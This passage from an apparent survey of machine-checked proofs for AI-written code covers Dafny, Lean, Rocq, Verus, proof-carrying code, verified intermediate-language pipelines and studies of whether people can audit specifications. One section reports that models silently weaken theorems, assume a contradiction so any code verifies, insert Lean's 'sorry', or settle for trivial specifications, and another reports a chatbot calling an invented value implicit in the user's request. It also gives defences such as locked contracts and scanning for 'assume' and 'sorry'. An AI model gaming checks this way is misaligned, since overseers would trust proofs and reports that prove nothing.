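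A passed check depends on every layer. Dafny's translator must produce a Boogie program whose correctness implies that of the original. Boogie must calculate formulas that match the meaning of its own language, and Z3 must be right when it says that no counterexample exists. Gladshtein and Leino (2026), in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, address the middle layer by proving that a program which generates such formulas is itself correct. Unless the solver emits a certificate, as in Philipp's system, an auditor who wants to recheck a Dafny result has to run the search again. (A later section covers known errors in such tools.)

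### Proofs as objects in Lean and Rocq

Proof assistants produce a proof that anyone can recheck without repeating the search. In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, here is a Lean proof that if A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C:

```lean
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : A → C :=
  fun a => g (f a)
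```

A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Given such a function f, and a function g that turns proofs of B into proofs of C, the proof of "A implies C" takes a proof `a` of A, applies f, and then applies g. The kernel checks this as a compiler checks types. It confirms that `a` proves A, so `f a` proves B and `g (f a)` proves C. If the author swaps f and g, the types no longer match and the kernel rejects the proof.

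To prove the list maximum in this style, an author would typically write `largest` as a recursive function, state the contract as a theorem about it, and prove the theorem by induction on the list. If the list has one element, that element is the answer. If it has more, the author assumes that the recursive call returns m, the largest of the elements after the first. The function then returns the larger of m and the first element. That value is in the list, and no element exceeds it. The assumption about m serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in Dafny.

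People rarely write the proof object for a longer theorem by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that search for parts of the proof and build them. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in the tactic doesn't put the result at risk, and neither does a mistake by a language model that writes the tactics.

The drawback is that the proofs are long and detailed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a Rocq proof of about 7,800 lines for a single transformation in a compiler. Claude wrote it in about four days, with a researcher pointing it to the next goal and sometimes explaining the reasoning when it got stuck. The same researcher had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. Whenever a step failed, Claude read the proof checker's error and tried again, often working for hours without supervision.

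### What each tool costs and asks the auditor to trust

Verus brings Dafny's approach to Rust. The author writes contracts and loop invariants next to ordinary Rust code, and Verus sends formulas to Z3. The main attraction is that the verified program is already in a language many teams ship. But both the code and the proof must follow Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory.

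| Tool | What the author writes besides the code | What the auditor trusts besides the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Contracts, loop invariants, occasional hints | Translation to Boogie, Boogie, Z3, the compiler to C#, Java or another language |
| Verus | The same, within Rust's memory rules | Translation from Rust to formulas, Z3, the Rust compiler |
| Lean | A theorem and a proof of it, mostly through tactics | The kernel, any axioms, the Lean compiler |
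| Rocq | A theorem and a proof of it, mostly through tactics | The kernel, any axioms, the translation to OCaml or another language |

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these tools directly, using contracts for 77 textbook algorithms written with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Language models had to supply both the code and the proof. In Dafny, the models could usually write valid code and use their attempts to work on the logic. In Verus, they often wrote code that the tool could not parse. In Lean, they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that do not exist. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about five times as many tasks in Dafny as in Lean. Some of that gap may come from the test, because keeping the contracts identical meant writing some of them in a way that is unnatural for Lean.

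These results concern the effort of producing a proof. An auditor who already has a proof needs to trust less software with Lean or Rocq, because a small kernel replaces the translation into formulas and the solver. Dafny and Verus seem more practical when the code changes often and the author's effort matters most.

### Proof-carrying code, step by step

An example from Necula and Lee shows how an operating system checks a stranger's program that comes with a proof. The system keeps a table in which each user's process has an entry containing a tag and a piece of data. The user may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. A user wants to install a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data if the tag is not zero.

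The operating system's published safety policy contains a procedure for calculating a verification condition from machine code, a list of permitted proof rules, and a precondition. Here, the precondition is that both parts of the entry are readable and that the data is writable if the tag is not zero.

The user runs the published procedure on the seven instructions. It works backwards from the last one, as in the weakest-precondition rules, and adds a requirement for each instruction that accesses memory. The resulting formula amounts to the claim that whenever the precondition is true, both parts are readable, and the data is writable if the tag is not zero. The user proves this formula by any available means and sends the proof with the program.

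The operating system recalculates the formula that needs proving from the instructions it received, rather than relying on the user's version. It then checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. If it does, the system runs the program with no further safety checks.

Suppose someone intercepts the package and removes the instruction that tests the tag. The recalculated formula then requires that the data always be writable. The old proof does not prove this, and no valid proof can, because the precondition does not guarantee it. An attacker might find a change that still has a valid proof, but then the changed program is also safe.

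Necula and Lee tested the scheme on four packet filters, short programs that select network traffic for an application. Their prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof unaided, but sometimes a person had to add a new fact about arithmetic. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Because the filters needed no safety checks while running, they were about ten times faster than the usual kind, which the operating system interpreted one instruction at a time.

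None of these filters contained a loop, but Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* extends the method to a program that does, one that adds up the numbers in a list. The programmer supplies the loop invariant, and the receiver doesn't need to trust it, for the same reason that a Dafny auditor doesn't. The policy in that example guarantees only that the program uses memory correctly and returns an integer, so a program that always returned 0 could also pass.

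### Why checking is easier than finding

An author may have to invent an invariant or an intermediate lemma to find a proof, and the code doesn't specify which one. There are infinitely many candidates, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. A program can check a finished proof without guessing, by confirming that each step follows one of a fixed list of rules.

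Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) observe in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that theorem provers tend to grow large and ugly, because no prover is general enough and people keep adding features. A checker can stay small. Their checker, built for proof-carrying code on Sparc processors, had a trusted base of fewer than 2,700 lines, whereas systems for running Java programs at the time required trust in 50,000 to 200,000 lines. Only about 800 lines of the trusted base were the checking program. The other 1,865 defined what "safe" means, and most of them described what each Sparc instruction does.

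An AI agent works well in this arrangement. It can try thousands of wrong invariants and broken proofs, which uses computing time but does not make the final check less reliable.

But the agent must not be able to change the statement of the theorem or the axioms, which Appel and colleagues list as the two things an adversary must never control. Language models interfere with both. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Zhao and colleagues found solutions that passed because the model had assumed a contradiction. This works because, by the rule for `assume`, wp(assume false, Q) is "false implies Q", which is true for every Q, so any code will pass. In Lean, a model can do the same with `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.

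An auditor can easily block these tricks by keeping the contract in a file that the agent cannot edit and searching for every `assume` and `sorry`. Lean's `#print axioms` command also lists every axiom a theorem depends on. But someone other than the agent still has to write or approve the contract, just as the operating system defines the safety policy in proof-carrying code.

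## How does a verified intermediate language sit between the request and the shipped code?

Most users describe what they want in ordinary language and need code in a language such as Python, for which few proof tools exist. To work around this, the agent writes and proves the program in an intermediate language with a built-in verifier, usually Dafny, and a compiler then translates it into the language that ships. The proof applies to the Dafny program rather than to the Python code the user runs.

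### From a request to Python

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. A language model first turns the request into a specification, such as the `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines of `Largest`. Dafny can check that the specification is well-formed, for example that it never refers to an element outside the list, but only the user can judge whether it matches the request.

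The model then writes the code and the annotations that the proof needs. *AxDafny* (2026), which describes an agent for this work, calls writing the code program synthesis and writing the annotations proof synthesis. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. The earlier version of `Largest`, which lacked the line `invariant best in xs`, failed only at proof synthesis.

When Dafny rejects a program, it reports which obligation failed and where, and for some failures it also gives a counterexample. For the missing invariant, the report would point to the line `ensures best in xs`. A simple control program passes the report to the model, which tries again until every obligation passes or the budget runs out. The specification has to stay locked throughout.

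Finally, a compiler translates the executable part. Dafny's compiler can produce C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and some pipelines also use it to produce Rust.

| Stage | Who or what produces it | Automatic check | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user | None | The request and its examples |
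| Specification | A model or a person | Whether it is well formed | The contract, or a summary in plain English |
| Code and proof | A model | The verifier checks every obligation | The code and annotations |
| Repair | A model, using the verifier's errors | The same check after every attempt | Failed attempts, and any change to the contract |
| Translation | A compiler | Usually tests | The shipped code |

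### A chatbot that hides its Dafny

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot, built at Amazon on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes Python using Dafny as the intermediate language. The team chose Dafny partly because it separates a specification from its implementation, so the user can settle the task with the model before it attempts an implementation. Dafny also compiles to several languages, so one proof can serve all of them. The drawback was that models had been trained on very little Dafny. GitHub had 409 repositories containing it, compared with more than 15 million containing Python.

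The user never sees any Dafny. The chatbot describes the formal specification in English and asks the user whether it is right. To test the description, the system has a model rebuild a Dafny program from the English alone, then has a model judge whether that program is equivalent to the original. If the two differ, the English has probably left something out. This check can be wrong, because it relies on a model's judgement rather than a proof.

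Li and colleagues demonstrate the chatbot on the FibFib sequence, which starts 0, 0, 1 and continues with the sum of the previous three terms. They deliberately mistyped the rule, writing n − 4 instead of n − 3. Term 3 then depends on term −1, which doesn't exist, so the definition is not valid in Dafny. The model seems to have fixed this by inventing a fourth starting value, fibfib(3) = 1. The chatbot's summary mentioned the new value but described it as implicit in the request. The user noticed and corrected the typo.

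A less careful user could have accepted the summary, and the model could then have proved its code correct for the wrong sequence. The user's examples contradicted the new definition, since they put fibfib(5) at 4 and the definition gives 3. But the chatbot turns such examples into `expect` statements, which Dafny checks when the program runs, not during verification, so the contradiction would have surfaced only at the end.

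After the proof, Dafny also generates extra inputs that exercise every block of the code, and tests check the postcondition on each of them. For FibFib, the tests compare the fast loop with the slow recursive definition that serves as its specification. The user receives the fast function, the slow definition and the tests in Python. The generated tests would miss a mistake in the slow definition, because the fast function would have the same mistake.

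The prototype found solutions for 144 of the 164 short Python tasks in HumanEval, and 127 of those solutions passed all the benchmark's tests. That is 77% of the tasks, compared with 86% when the same model wrote Python directly. Using direct Python whenever the prototype found no solution would have given about 88%. These figures are weak evidence for the value of the proofs because the example prompt contained no postcondition, and neither did most verified programs from a reproduction of the pipeline, according to *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), an audit covered in a later section.

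Of the 17 solutions that failed the tests, only about half used a wrong algorithm. Others failed because the request was ambiguous or because the compiled code was incompatible with ordinary Python. A Python list can hold a number, a string and `None` together, but a Dafny list holds elements of one type. The model therefore has to wrap the three values in a new type, and the compiled function returns wrapper objects that don't equal the corresponding plain Python values. Li and colleagues consider this incompatibility one of the main obstacles to the approach.

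The compiled Python was also hard to read, with variable names such as `d_0_a_`. The chatbot had a language model rewrite it in a more natural style, without checking that the new version behaved the same. This undoes much of the benefit of the proof, because an unchecked model writes the final text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of 159 studies of language models in compilers, hold that any workflow in which a model modifies code directly needs a separate step to validate the result. (For the benchmark, the prototype used the compiler's output with only small changes.)

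### Seven agents and four checks

VCG, a system from the company Emergence AI, divides the same work among seven agents. They include a planner that splits the problem into components, a specification agent that writes a Dafny specification for each one, an implementation agent that writes the code, and a prover agent that runs the repair loop. All of them ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the tests that Vempaty and colleagues report. A component ships as verified only if it passes four checks:

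1. Dafny accepts it.
2. Its contract refers to the specification.
3. It gives the right answers on the examples in the problem description.
4. It compiles to Python or Rust.

VCG's second check exists because Dafny accepts methods with very weak postconditions. Suppose the specification file defines a predicate `IsMaximum(xs, r)`, but the method's only postcondition is `r >= 0`. Dafny would then accept code that always returns 0. The check searches the implementation's syntax tree for at least one `ensures` clause that names a predicate or function from the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. When the developers audited an early version of VCG, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this check.

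The check covers only names, so it accepts even a predicate that is true of everything. Although the two `ensures` lines of `Largest` are a complete contract, it would reject them because they state the property directly instead of naming a predicate from another file.

Because the program is divided into components, an auditor can read several short contracts instead of one long one. But someone also needs to check the plan, because each contract covers a single component and correct components can still form a wrong program. For Rust, VCG tries to verify every component, and a program counts as fully verified only if all of them pass. Its Python programs can include unverified connecting code, so an auditor would need to ask which parts have a proof.

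Emergence AI's *VCG*, the company's own account of the Python version, reports a 66.9% pass rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. Excluding samples that the test software failed to run would raise the rate to about 72.6%.

### Starting from a program that already exists

LLMLift, an older system described in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), translates working programs into specialised languages, such as Spark's for processing large datasets. The original program serves as the specification, so users don't have to formalise a request. The translated program must give the same result on every input.

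LLMLift uses Python as the intermediate language, for the opposite reason to the one that led Li and colleagues to Dafny. Python has no built-in verifier, but models write it well. The prompt defines each Spark operation as a short Python function, and the model must express the old program using only those functions. For a Java loop that adds up all the numbers below 100 in a list, the model writes:

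```python
reduce(map(data, lambda i: ite(i < 100, i, 0)), lambda a, b: a + b)
```

The `map` part replaces every number that is 100 or more with 0, and the `reduce` part adds up the results. On the list 50, 200, 7, it adds 50, 0 and 7 to get 57, as the Java loop does. The model also writes a loop invariant, which states that the Java loop's running total always equals the expression's result on the elements visited so far. Fixed rules translate the expression and the invariant into formulas, and an SMT solver checks that the expression and the Java loop give the same result on every list. Other fixed rules then produce the Spark code.

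Bhatia and colleagues used LLMLift to build translators for four specialised languages. It solved seven more benchmark problems than earlier tools that didn't use language models, and was about six times faster on average. Nobody has to write or read a contract, but any bug in the old program carries over to the new one. The proof depends on the Python definitions matching the real operations. For example, the Python version of `reduce` returns 0 for an empty list, as the Java loop does, but Spark's `reduce` raises an error on an empty dataset.

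*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) starts with Python that an AI has already written. Claude Sonnet 4 adds types to the Python and translates it, with a contract, into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification platform. An automatic prover, Alt-Ergo, then checks the result, and the model has up to 10 attempts at repair. In a test on ten small functions, those built from `if` statements took 1.5 attempts on average, those with `for` loops 4, and those with `while` loops 5.5. The one failure the paper describes is bubble sort. About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge of Why3's libraries, and about 30% were syntax mistakes.

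TrustedCode ships the original Python instead of translating the proved program back, so only the model's translation connects the shipped code to the proof. For the function that sums a list, the model passed on its tenth attempt by replacing the loop with a recursive function. For binary search, it had trouble with Python's decimal numbers and switched to integers. These proofs may be valid, but they are about different programs from the ones in use. Danial and Khan also found that the model fell back on the simplest specification when it could not prove a more complex postcondition. An auditor would have to compare the Python with the WhyML by hand, which is about as much work as reading the Python. Compiling from the proved language to the shipped one, as VCG does, seems clearly better.

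### Djinnlang: programming by specification

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, remove the English stage altogether. In their language, the programmer writes only a specification and never any executable code. Here is a complete program for `largest`, adapted from their own example:

```
func largest(xs: seq<int>) -> m: int
requires |xs| > 0:
    m in xs
    for x in xs:
        x <= m
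```

The `for` line means that `x <= m` holds for every x in the list, and is not a loop. A conventional translator, which uses no language model, turns these five lines into Dafny proof obligations and empty function bodies. A coding agent fills in the code and proofs, Dafny checks them, and Dafny's compiler produces the program that runs.

What sets Djinnlang apart is a rule that every function's specification must allow exactly one output for each input. If pre(x) is the precondition and q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the specification for input x, the agent must prove two statements:

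```
pre(x) ∧ q(x, a) ∧ q(x, b)  ⇒  a = b
pre(x)  ⇒  some output o exists with q(x, o)
```

For `largest`, the first statement follows from the earlier argument that its contract allows only one answer. If the programmer forgot the line `m in xs`, both 7 and 8 would be acceptable answers for the list 5, 3, 7, and no agent could prove the statement. The rule therefore catches weak contracts that VCG's check on names would miss. Djinnlang functions also can't have side effects, so the agent couldn't add code that copies the list into a file. Programs that need side effects must specify which ones happen and in what order.

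The rule doesn't guarantee that the specification matches what the programmer wanted. The FibFib definition with the invented starting value gives exactly one answer for every n, so Djinnlang would accept it if a programmer wrote it. But the agent could not add that value itself, because it cannot edit the specification. Before each check, the tool regenerates the obligations from the programmer's text and confirms that they all appear unchanged in the agent's file. It also rejects files that contain `assume` or other commands for skipping a proof.

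Henniger and colleagues tested Djinnlang on a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. The three specifications total 317 lines. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each using its own company's coding tool, both proved all 256 obligations. Claude's first verified versions cost about $360 at list prices and Astra's about $16, although differences in accounting make the figures hard to compare.

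The cheaper programs ran much more slowly. After a round of optimisation, Claude's compressor took 0.63 seconds on 4 MB of text and Astra's took 25.6. Astra's first version had passed every proof, but it ran out of stack memory and crashed on all three of the large files used to time it. The specification covers only what the program returns, not how much time or memory it uses. Henniger and colleagues also exclude from Djinnlang's scope any code that must not leak secrets through its timing.

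The researchers call the specification the only trusted text that a human produces, but in the three tests a language model drafted the specifications and the researchers checked them. The trusted base also includes the translator, any Dafny helper code that a specification uses, the input and output code, and Dafny, Boogie and Z3. The translator is itself written in 4,088 lines of Djinnlang, and Astra produced 31,823 lines of proof for it. Four of the obligations from early drafts were impossible to prove because the specification was wrong, so the compiler caught real mistakes by its human authors.

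### Checkpoints inside ordinary code

A team can also keep its Python and put formal statements inside it. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, train models to insert assertions at important points in a program. One of their examples merges overlapping intervals. The method works only if the intervals are sorted by their starting points, but the faulty program sorts them by their end points:

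```python
intervals.sort(key=lambda p: p[1])
assert all(intervals[i][0] <= intervals[i+1][0]
           for i in range(len(intervals) - 1))
```

Given the intervals from 10 to 20 and from 1 to 100, the faulty program would return one interval from 10 to 100 instead of 1 to 100. The assertion stops the program right after the sort, which shows the reviewer where the mistake is. A contract on the whole function would show only that the final answer is wrong. But the assertion can catch mistakes only on inputs that someone runs, so it is a form of testing.

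A useful assertion must hold in correct programs and fail in faulty ones. The statement `assert len(intervals) >= 0` always holds, so it can never expose a fault. Le-Anh and colleagues measure both qualities, creating faulty programs by changing one line in correct ones. On 150 competition problems, their training raised the correctness score of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the average share of faulty variants that an assertion rejected from 26% to 68%. Guided by the assertions, the trained model repaired 28.3% of faulty programs on its first attempt, compared with 26.1% for the original model without them. At a score of 0.81, many assertions still fail on correct code, so a reviewer could not treat every failure as a bug.

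### What the extra language costs

An intermediate language lets an auditor review a rule once, even when the shipped code is in several languages. If a company needs the same access-rights rule in Java and Python, a reviewer can approve one contract and Dafny can check one proof. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) notes that Amazon implemented authorisation and encryption logic in Dafny and put the generated Java into production.

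But the reviewer has to be able to read that contract. Most programmers don't know Dafny, and the chatbot's English summaries come from a model that may describe the contract wrongly. Contracts are much easier to learn to read than proofs, so a team could manage with a few people who know the notation. Maintenance is also harder, because every change has to go through the Dafny program. If an engineer fixes an urgent fault directly in the compiled Python, the proof no longer covers that code, and the next compilation will erase the fix.

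Translation adds its own risks. When Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the chatbot's pipeline, 209 of the 9,731 programs that Dafny accepted on LiveCodeBench v6 could not be compiled to Python. Those failures were visible, but a compiler that silently changed a program's meaning would be worse. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) removes that danger for part of the language with a compiler that is proved correct (discussed in a later section).

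Proving code in the language that ships avoids this extra translation. Verus does this for Rust, and the agents that Philipp supervised did it in SPARK. With this approach, reviewers read the same code they maintain, and the usual compiler is the only translation step between the proved code and the machine code.

For a team that ships Rust, this seems the better choice whenever the agent can manage it, though the comparison by Zhao and colleagues suggests that Verus is harder for models than Dafny. An intermediate language may also be a poor match for code that controls memory directly. For example, *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that generates and proves programs inside Lean, does not yet handle the memory rules of C++ or Rust. An intermediate language makes the most sense for Python, where a team that wants a proof has few other options.

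## Can people read and approve the specification?

A proof moves the reviewer's work from the code to the specification, so it helps only if the reviewer can judge the specification correctly. The notation makes some difference to how hard that is. Suppose that a user asks an agent to look for a file at `/etc/file.txt` and, if there is none, to make one that contains the word "beginning". In Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely, the agent could write:

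```yaml
- ansible.builtin.copy:
    dest: /etc/file.txt
    content: "beginning"
    force: false
```

The condition in the request depends entirely on the last line, `force: false`, which makes Ansible leave an existing file alone. Without that line, Ansible overwrites the file. A reviewer who doesn't know the command could easily miss this.

A Dafny contract for the same task could represent the computer's files as a map from paths to contents:

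```dafny
method CreateIfMissing(before: map<string, string>)
    returns (after: map<string, string>)
  ensures "/etc/file.txt" in before ==> after == before
  ensures "/etc/file.txt" !in before ==>
    after == before["/etc/file.txt" := "beginning"]
```

The contract covers both cases and forbids changes to any other file, but the reviewer has to know the notation. A third version uses a restricted form of English:

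```
if file "/etc/file.txt" not exists then
create file at "/etc/file.txt" with content="beginning"
```

Anyone who understands the request can read this query. However, it has an important gap because it doesn't specify what should happen if the file exists.

### Astrogator

The query comes from Astrogator, a system for checking AI-written Ansible programs. Councilman, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025). They designed its query language for users who can't program. Each instruction has a verb, a description and some arguments, as in "delete directory at /home/mydata/web", and users can combine instructions with semicolons and conditions.

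The language hides details that a user may not know. On Debian, for example, the package for the Python library numpy is called `python3-numpy`. The user approves "install numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the right package name for each operating system.

In the full system that Councilman and colleagues propose, a language model drafts the query and the user confirms that it matches the request. Another model writes the program, and the verifier checks the program against the query. The user then sees a list of anything the program does or assumes beyond the query, such as installing git before downloading a repository, and accepts or rejects these extras. So far, the researchers have built only the query language and the verifier.

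The verifier translates the query and the program into the same simple notation, which describes a computer as a set of things that may exist, such as files, users and packages, and their properties, such as a file's owner. It then works through both without fixing the computer's starting state. Whenever a step depends on an unknown fact, it follows both possibilities. Here is the result for the file query and for a program that lacks `force: false`:

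| Starting state | What the query requires | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| File missing | Create it with "beginning" | Creates it with "beginning" |
| File exists | Nothing | Overwrites it with "beginning" |

For each case in the query, the verifier looks for a case in the program that has compatible starting assumptions and makes every required change. The verifier allows additional changes, because a short query can't list every harmless step. The faulty program therefore passes, because the verifier treats the overwriting as an additional change. In the tests, four programs that always overwrote the file passed for this reason. The Dafny contract would have rejected them, because it requires `after == before` when the file exists.

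### What the 83% and 92% measure

Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 21 tasks, most of them based on questions in online forums and on public Ansible code. The tasks include copying a file, installing numpy and letting a group run administrator commands without a password. The researchers' own solutions took at most four steps each. Five small open models and GPT-4 each wrote 10 programs per task, 1,260 in total. The researchers ran nearly all of them on virtual machines, and 334 worked.

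The verifier accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). The 92% is less impressive because 643 of the incorrect programs had syntax errors or failed to run to the end, which a trial run on a spare machine would have exposed without any specification.

An auditor would probably care more about how many of the accepted programs were correct, which was 277 of 347, or 80%. A better model would raise that share even with the same verifier, since it would write fewer incorrect programs.

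One task accounts for 49 of the 70 incorrect programs that passed. The request was to copy a file from one path to another, and the researchers meant both paths to be on the remote computer. The models' programs instead copied the file from the controller, the machine that sends the commands. Like the English request, the query `copy file from "/scratch/file.txt" to "/home/user/data.txt"` doesn't specify which machine each path is on. The verifier accepted the programs on the assumption that the controller's file had the right contents. It listed that assumption in its output, but the evaluation ignored such lists and had no users to read them. Without this task, 93% of the accepted programs would have been correct.

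When the verifier rejected a correct program, it was usually because the knowledge base allowed only one of several right answers. For instance, the verifier required the line `LC_ALL=C` in a settings file and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well.

### Why a narrow domain makes this possible

Near-English queries work for Ansible because its users mostly do the same things to the same kinds of objects. "Install", "file" and "user" have settled meanings, and specialists can define them once. Ansible programs are also easy to analyse, because their loops are simple and each command calls a module whose effects take only a few lines to describe.

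Councilman and colleagues argue that most of the verifier could be reused for other languages, including shell scripts and the parts of C programs that manage files and processes. This seems plausible for the notation that describes changes to a computer. But each language would need its own query language, a new translator and a description of every command. Shell scripts would be a hard test of this claim. Astrogator does not support them, and it rejected all 130 programs that contained shell commands, even though some of those programs worked.

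The researchers themselves doubt that the approach suits general-purpose languages such as Python. They expect that a query language for Python would either limit what users can express or fill up with low-level detail. For example, in the list-maximum function, the query "return the largest number in the list" is easy to read, but someone has to define "largest" for the verifier, and that definition would be the two `ensures` lines of the Dafny contract. A specialist can define common terms once, but a company would have to write and check definitions for its own terms, such as "eligible for a refund".

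*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose standards for network messages into a specialised language for data formats. A compiler then produces C or Rust code that is proved to read those messages safely and correctly. 3DGen has produced code for 20 standard formats. Like Astrogator, it depends on a language that experts designed for one kind of task, so this evidence also comes from a narrow domain.

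### Approving a policy once

Reading a query for every program still takes a lot of work if an agent writes hundreds of programs a day. In his talk *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026), a programming-language designer known for his work on C#, proposes that people write their business rules once and have a machine check every plan against them. As in his Guardians system, the agent must write its whole plan before it acts, and the plan runs only if a verifier can prove that it obeys the rules.

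Meijer's example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. In his system, both the rules and the plan consist of Horn clauses, which are statements of the form "this holds if all of these hold". A simplified version looks like this:

```
allowed(model, price)         if  floor(model, f) and price >= f
deal(customer, model, price)  if  offer(customer, model, price)
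```

The first line is the dealer's rule that no car may sell below its floor price. The second is the agent's plan, which accepts any offer. The rule defines a table of permitted sales, and the plan defines a table of the sales it could make. The plan is safe if every sale in its table is also in the rule's table. An SMT solver checks this by searching for a customer, a model and a price that the plan accepts and the rule forbids. If the floor price is $30,000, an offer of $1 is a counterexample, so the plan never runs. The agent can then write a new plan that accepts only offers at or above the floor.

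Meijer uses the same search to check for leaks, where a counterexample is a path from private data to the web, and to check permissions, where it is a user who could act without authorisation. He accepts that the verifier will sometimes block safe plans, because asking an agent for another plan takes almost no effort.

Approving one policy instead of many programs saves far more reading than any improvement in notation could. But a mistake in the policy affects every plan. If someone enters a floor price of $3,000 instead of $30,000, the verifier will approve every sale above $3,000. A policy also covers only what an agent must not do, so a plan that sells the customer the wrong car at a fair price would pass. To check that a plan does what the user asked, Meijer has the system automatically translate each request into a formal specification, and someone then has to judge whether the translation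 is correct.

Meijer says that his notation reads like English and that anyone who understands SQL, the standard database language, can follow it. He doesn't report testing this with readers.

### How well people judge formal specifications

Experiments give reason to doubt that people can read and approve specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which describes how values change over time. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491.

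Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether this was because no plan could meet it or because some plans that met it would lose. An auditor similarly has to decide whether all code that meets a contract would be acceptable.

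The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score about 33%, and always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Some answers may have been marked wrong because participants rejected a specification for the wrong reason, which would do less harm in an audit. But the participants leaned towards approval. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they answered incorrectly more than half the time.

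Rewriting the formulas did not significantly improve accuracy, even though participants preferred a version in indented English to the raw formulas and to decision trees. This casts some doubt on the English-like notation that Astrogator and Meijer both rely on, although Astrogator's queries describe simpler tasks. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

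Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence that people can interpret such formulas. None of the 25 papers that made this claim had tested it on anyone but their own authors. The few studies that did test people involved only trained readers. In one, students in a verification class were right 89% of the time about the symbols of the specification language Z, but only 63% about its incomplete operations.

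People do better when they only have to restate a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which the speaker's introduction to this logic contained a mistake that nobody else seemed to notice. They gave students and researchers short formulas to put into English and English sentences to turn into formulas:

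| Participants | Wrong when putting formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Someone who wants a train's door to stay closed whenever the engine is on might write "engine on implies door closed". In this logic, that formula applies only to the first moment, so the door could open a second later. When reading formulas, people often forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually.

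These results support having a model write the specification and a person read it, since people made fewer errors when reading than when writing. But restating a formula is easier than working out what it permits. A reviewer might explain every line of a contract correctly and still not notice that a useless program satisfies it.

### Confirming examples instead of formulas

People may find it easier to judge examples than specifications. TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, asks users to confirm test cases before it shows them any code. Lahiri gives the example of the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder asks whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the candidate programs that keep repeats.

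To choose its questions, TiCoder runs each possible test on all the candidate programs and gives priority to tests that divide them evenly, because either answer then removes half of the candidates. A test that every candidate passes would not help choose among them.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia, looked for the correct program among five candidates in each of three short Python tasks. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty candidates, and the fifth was a reference solution. Each participant did one task without tests, one in which they judged two tests as right or wrong, and one in which they supplied the expected outputs themselves. They succeeded 40% of the time without tests, 84% when judging tests and 64% when supplying outputs. Only the improvement from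 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Judging tests also made the work feel less demanding and did not take significantly longer.

Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers reduced the list to three or four. The researchers had also chosen tasks for which the model produced useful tests, and an auditor could not count on having such tests.

One task asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw the claim that 1, 2, 4, 6 should give 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. That would resemble the bias towards approval in the capture-the-flag experiment.

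None of these experiments had auditors approve formal specifications for AI-written code. The TiCoder study comes closest, but its participants confirmed individual tests and then read programs of a few lines.

### Are specifications easier to audit than code?

Supporters argue that formal specifications are shorter than code and change less often. Lahiri notes that one class invariant, a statement that holds for a data structure between operations, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For a list that must stay sorted, the invariant is "each element is no larger than the next". It applies to every function that changes the list and stays the same if an agent replaces those functions with faster ones.

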